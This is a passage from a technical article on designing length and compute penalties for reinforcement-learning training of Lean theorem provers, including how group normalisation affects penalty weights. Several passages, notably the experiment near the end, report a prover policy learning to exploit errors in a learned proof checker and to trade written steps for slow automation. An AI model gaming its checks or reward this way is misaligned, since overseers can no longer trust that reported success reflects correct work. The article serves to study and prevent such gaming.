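| A | a case split with automation in every case | 20 | 60,000 | 90,000 | 1.0 s |
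| B | the kernel evaluates a decision procedure | 25 | 400 | 70,000 | 4.0 s |
| C | a long search that finds a small certificate | 60 | 3,000 | 50,000 | 0.02 s |
| D | explicit steps | 200 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 0.05 s |

Each measure has a different winner:

| Criterion | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Tokens | A, B, C, D |
| Shared size | B, C, D, A |
| Heartbeats | D, C, B, A |
| Kernel time | C, D, A, B |

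Gu and colleagues suggest that optimizing a combination of length and heartbeats could improve both readability and speed. To add the two, one can divide each by its value for a reference proof, as Lean Refactor Arena does. If the reference has 200 tokens and uses 100,000 heartbeats, the weighted sum is

S = a · (tokens / 200) + (1 − a) · (heartbeats / 100,000),

where a is the weight on tokens and a lower score is better. With equal weights, C wins with 0.40, ahead of B with 0.41, A with 0.50 and D with 0.54. But the winner depends on a:

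- D wins if a is below 0.375;
- C wins between 0.375 and about 0.53;
- B wins between about 0.53 and 0.89;
- A wins above 0.89.

Any of the four proofs can therefore receive the highest reward, and a small change in the weight is enough to make B score higher than C, even though B's kernel time is 200 times as long.

A ceiling is easier to interpret. Suppose the policy should minimize tokens but use no more than 75,000 heartbeats. This rules out A, and B has the fewest tokens of the remaining proofs. Adding a ceiling of 0.5 seconds on kernel time also rules out B, which makes C the best choice. A designer can base these ceilings on practical needs, such as how long a user will wait, but it is hard to say how many heartbeats should count as much as one token.

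A ceiling on heartbeats can also select proofs that no weighted sum would. If C used 62,000 heartbeats instead of 50,000, then at every value of a, either B or D would have a better weighted sum. With a ceiling of 65,000 heartbeats, C would still be selected because it would have the fewest tokens of the proofs under the ceiling.

Like a time limit, a ceiling does not reward improving a proof that is already below it, and a little measurement noise can change the reward of a proof near the boundary. For most purposes, a penalty on tokens with generous ceilings on heartbeats and kernel time is a good compromise. The ceilings stop the policy from saving tokens by using very slow tactics, and the token count, which is exact and quick to compute, provides a continuous incentive to shorten proofs.

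### How group-based training changes the weight

The weight of a penalty may not work as its designer expects, because many training systems, like ProofOptimizer's, compare each proof's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same theorem. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which gives the proof's advantage:

A_i = (R_i − R̄) / σ_R

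R_i is the reward of the i-th of the group's G proofs, and R̄ and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes proofs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If the reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one, a group in which every proof is correct has no effect on training. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of the update depends on √(k(G − k))/G, where G is the number of proofs in the group and k is the number that are correct. This is largest when half the proofs are correct and zero when all or none are.

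Now suppose all the proofs are correct and each has a cost c_i, so that its reward is R_i = 1 − w · c_i, where w is positive. Then:

- the mean reward is 1 − w · c̄, where c̄ is the mean cost;
- each reward differs from the mean by −w · (c_i − c̄);
- the standard deviation of the rewards is w · σ_c, where σ_c is the standard deviation of the costs.

Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives

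A_i = −w · (c_i − c̄) / (w · σ_c) = −(c_i − c̄) / σ_c.

The weight w cancels out, so the update depends only on cost. If the four proofs above form a group and the cost is heartbeats, A gets an advantage of −1.17, B −0.51, C 0.15 and D 1.53, whether w is 0.01 or 0.5. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, but the constant matters only if the rewards are almost identical.

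The weight still matters when some proofs fail. If the group also contains four wrong proofs and costs are in units of 100,000 heartbeats, the advantages of D and A differ by only about 0.016 at w = 0.01, because the gap between right and wrong proofs now makes up nearly all of the standard deviation. Without the four failures, they differ by 2.70. A small weight chosen to protect correctness therefore makes the penalty very weak on difficult theorems but leaves it at full strength on easy ones.

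Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies noise. If the policy writes the same proof four times and the measured times differ by 1%, the advantages are as large as if the times had differed by a factor of ten. A training system can avoid this by treating times as equal when they differ by less than the measurement error.

Without the division, the advantage in an all-correct group is −w · (c_i − c̄), so halving the weight halves the penalty's effect. ProofOptimizer's training omits the division, so a group whose proofs all cut length by between 50% and 51% has little effect on training.

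DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops groups in which every proof is correct. Ji and colleagues, who used it to train Leanabell-Prover-V2, state that each group must contain at least one valid and one invalid proof. A reward penalty then affects only theorems that the policy sometimes fails to prove, even though it would be safest to save work on the theorems it always proves. In their training run, the share of theorems with only correct attempts grew over time, so such a penalty would stop applying to more of them. To keep the penalty on those theorems, a designer can instead drop only the groups whose rewards are all equal.

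Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalizing each reward separately before adding them. In an all-correct group, the correctness part is zero and the cost part is multiplied by the weight w, so w again controls how much the group matters relative to others. But the method still divides the costs by their standard deviation, which magnifies tiny differences between them.

### When a correct proof gets a negative advantage

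Even if every correct proof gets a higher reward than a failed one, training can make some correct proofs less likely. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with six answers, three correct. After a length penalty, the correct answers get rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the wrong ones get 0. The advantage of the third correct answer falls from 1 to −0.17 because its reward is now below the group's average.

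Long correct answers receive negative advantages more often as the policy improves. *Think Twice* (2026) describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer no longer than the median correct answer and 0.5 for a longer one. If half of the correct answers are short, correct answers earn 0.75 on average, and the group's average reward is 0.75 times the fraction of answers that are correct. Once more than two-thirds of the answers are correct, this average exceeds 0.5, so every long correct answer has a negative advantage.

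*SmartThinker* (2026) derives a limit on the weight that prevents this. For the reward 1 − w · c_i, it becomes

w ≤ f / (c_max − c̄),

where f is the fraction of proofs that fail, c_max is the highest cost of a correct proof, and c̄ is the average cost over the group, with failures counted as 0. Suppose seven of eight proofs are correct, six with a cost of 0.2 and one with a cost of 1. The average cost is 0.275, so the limit is 0.125/0.725, or about 0.17. At w = 0.2, the expensive proof earns 0.80, just below the group's average of 0.82.

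If no proof fails and the costs differ, the limit on the penalty weight is zero, so no positive weight satisfies it. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) sets a weaker condition that protects only a correct answer of average length, but reports that even this condition can fail when every answer is correct.

The penalty is meant to favor proofs that score lower on the chosen measure, so a negative advantage for a correct proof isn't always a mistake. It becomes harmful if the higher-scoring proof uses a method that the policy will need for harder theorems, while the lower-scoring ones use a trick that works only on this theorem. *Think Twice* proposes raising negative advantages of correct answers to zero. This removes the direct pressure against long correct proofs, though they may still lose probability as short ones become more likely.

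### Safeguards for a penalty during training

The following reward includes several safeguards:

R(*x*) = 1 − w · min(1, m(*x*)/m_ref) if Lean accepts *x*, and R(*x*) = 0 otherwise.

Here m(*x*) is the value of the chosen measure for the proof, and m_ref is its value for a reference proof of the same theorem. At w = 0.2, every correct proof receives a reward between 0.8 and 1, so a failed attempt never receives a higher reward than a correct proof.

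A proof whose measured value is above the reference value, m_ref, gets the same reward as one that equals it, so the model can explore long proofs without a further penalty. If no reference proof exists, m_ref could be the median value for the correct proofs found so far. Using m_ref makes reductions comparable across theorems only if the training algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If it does, m_ref cancels, as w does, in any group where every proof is correct and has a value below m_ref.

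The reward also penalizes only correct proofs. If wrong proofs were penalized too, the policy would learn from a group of them to reduce the penalty while still failing, and the weight would again cancel. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested this on a small model that solves math problems in ordinary language. The model's performance collapsed in all three runs that penalized the length of wrong answers. With the smallest weight, 0.01, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 65.8% and average response length fell from 5,553 tokens to 901.

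The problem with a group of wrong answers is that the advantages don't shrink as the answers' lengths become more similar. Lee and colleagues argue that the advantages can grow without limit, but in their own example with two answers, each advantage has a size of exactly 1 however small the difference in length. Penalizing only correct answers isn't enough to prevent collapse, because one of the two runs that rewarded only short correct answers also collapsed. As a further safeguard, Lee and colleagues reduce the penalty's weight automatically when accuracy drops.

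Making the penalty depend on correctness also stops the policy from choosing the easier goal. Liu and colleagues found that a model may concentrate on whichever reward is easier to get, almost regardless of how the rewards are weighted. Writing a short script is much easier than proving a theorem, so a separate bonus for short scripts would be risky.

The cost has to include auxiliary declarations. The designer should also fix the versions of Lean, Mathlib and the checker for a training run, record them with each reference cost, and remeasure the reference costs after any upgrade.

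Finally, the training system should log the measures that it doesn't optimize. If tokens fall while heartbeats or kernel time rise, the policy is probably replacing written steps with slower automation. Measuring a random sample of proofs at regular intervals would be enough to detect this. The system should also log the success rate with many attempts, since it can fall while the success rate with one attempt rises.

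An experiment by Milikic and colleagues shows why such checks matter. They cut the time per training step by about 31% by using neural networks to predict Lean's verdict on proofs that Lean had not finished checking. The prover's final single-attempt success rate was almost the same as with Lean alone, but the policy seems to have learned to exploit errors in the predictions. The share of wrong proofs that the networks accepted rose from 17.8% at step 25 to 28.9% at step 250. When a much weaker network replaced them, that share reached 99.6%. A policy trained on an imperfect measure of checking cost could similarly learn to exploit the measure's flaws, and the reward alone wouldn't reveal this.

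### Shortening proofs after training

A designer can also train the prover only to find correct proofs and shorten them afterwards. The training reward then needs no penalty weight and gives the prover no incentive to hide work from the length measure. Shortening starts from a proof that Lean has already accepted, so a failed attempt wastes some computation but leaves the original proof available.

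Shortening proofs afterwards also makes it easy to change the measure. From the same set of candidates, one can choose the version with the fewest tokens for people to read and the version with the lowest kernel time for rechecking. Changing the measure in a training penalty would require retraining the prover. Shortening afterwards also limits the work to proofs that somebody wants to keep, whereas a training run produces thousands of attempts that nobody will use.

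The main drawback is the compute needed per proof, since Gu and colleagues needed thousands of candidates for each of their shortest results. That may be acceptable for a library of a few thousand theorems, but less so for a system that writes millions of proofs. A model trained to shorten proofs in a single attempt would use less compute.

Readability, rechecking, storage and training data all concern finished proofs, so shortening proofs after they are found is the safer default for these purposes. But this can't reduce the compute used in training, and it can't help with proofs that exceed the output or time limit, because there is no accepted proof to shorten. A penalty during training makes most sense when these limits prevent the prover from completing proofs. In that case, a designer could first train for correctness alone and add a small penalty once the success rate levels off.
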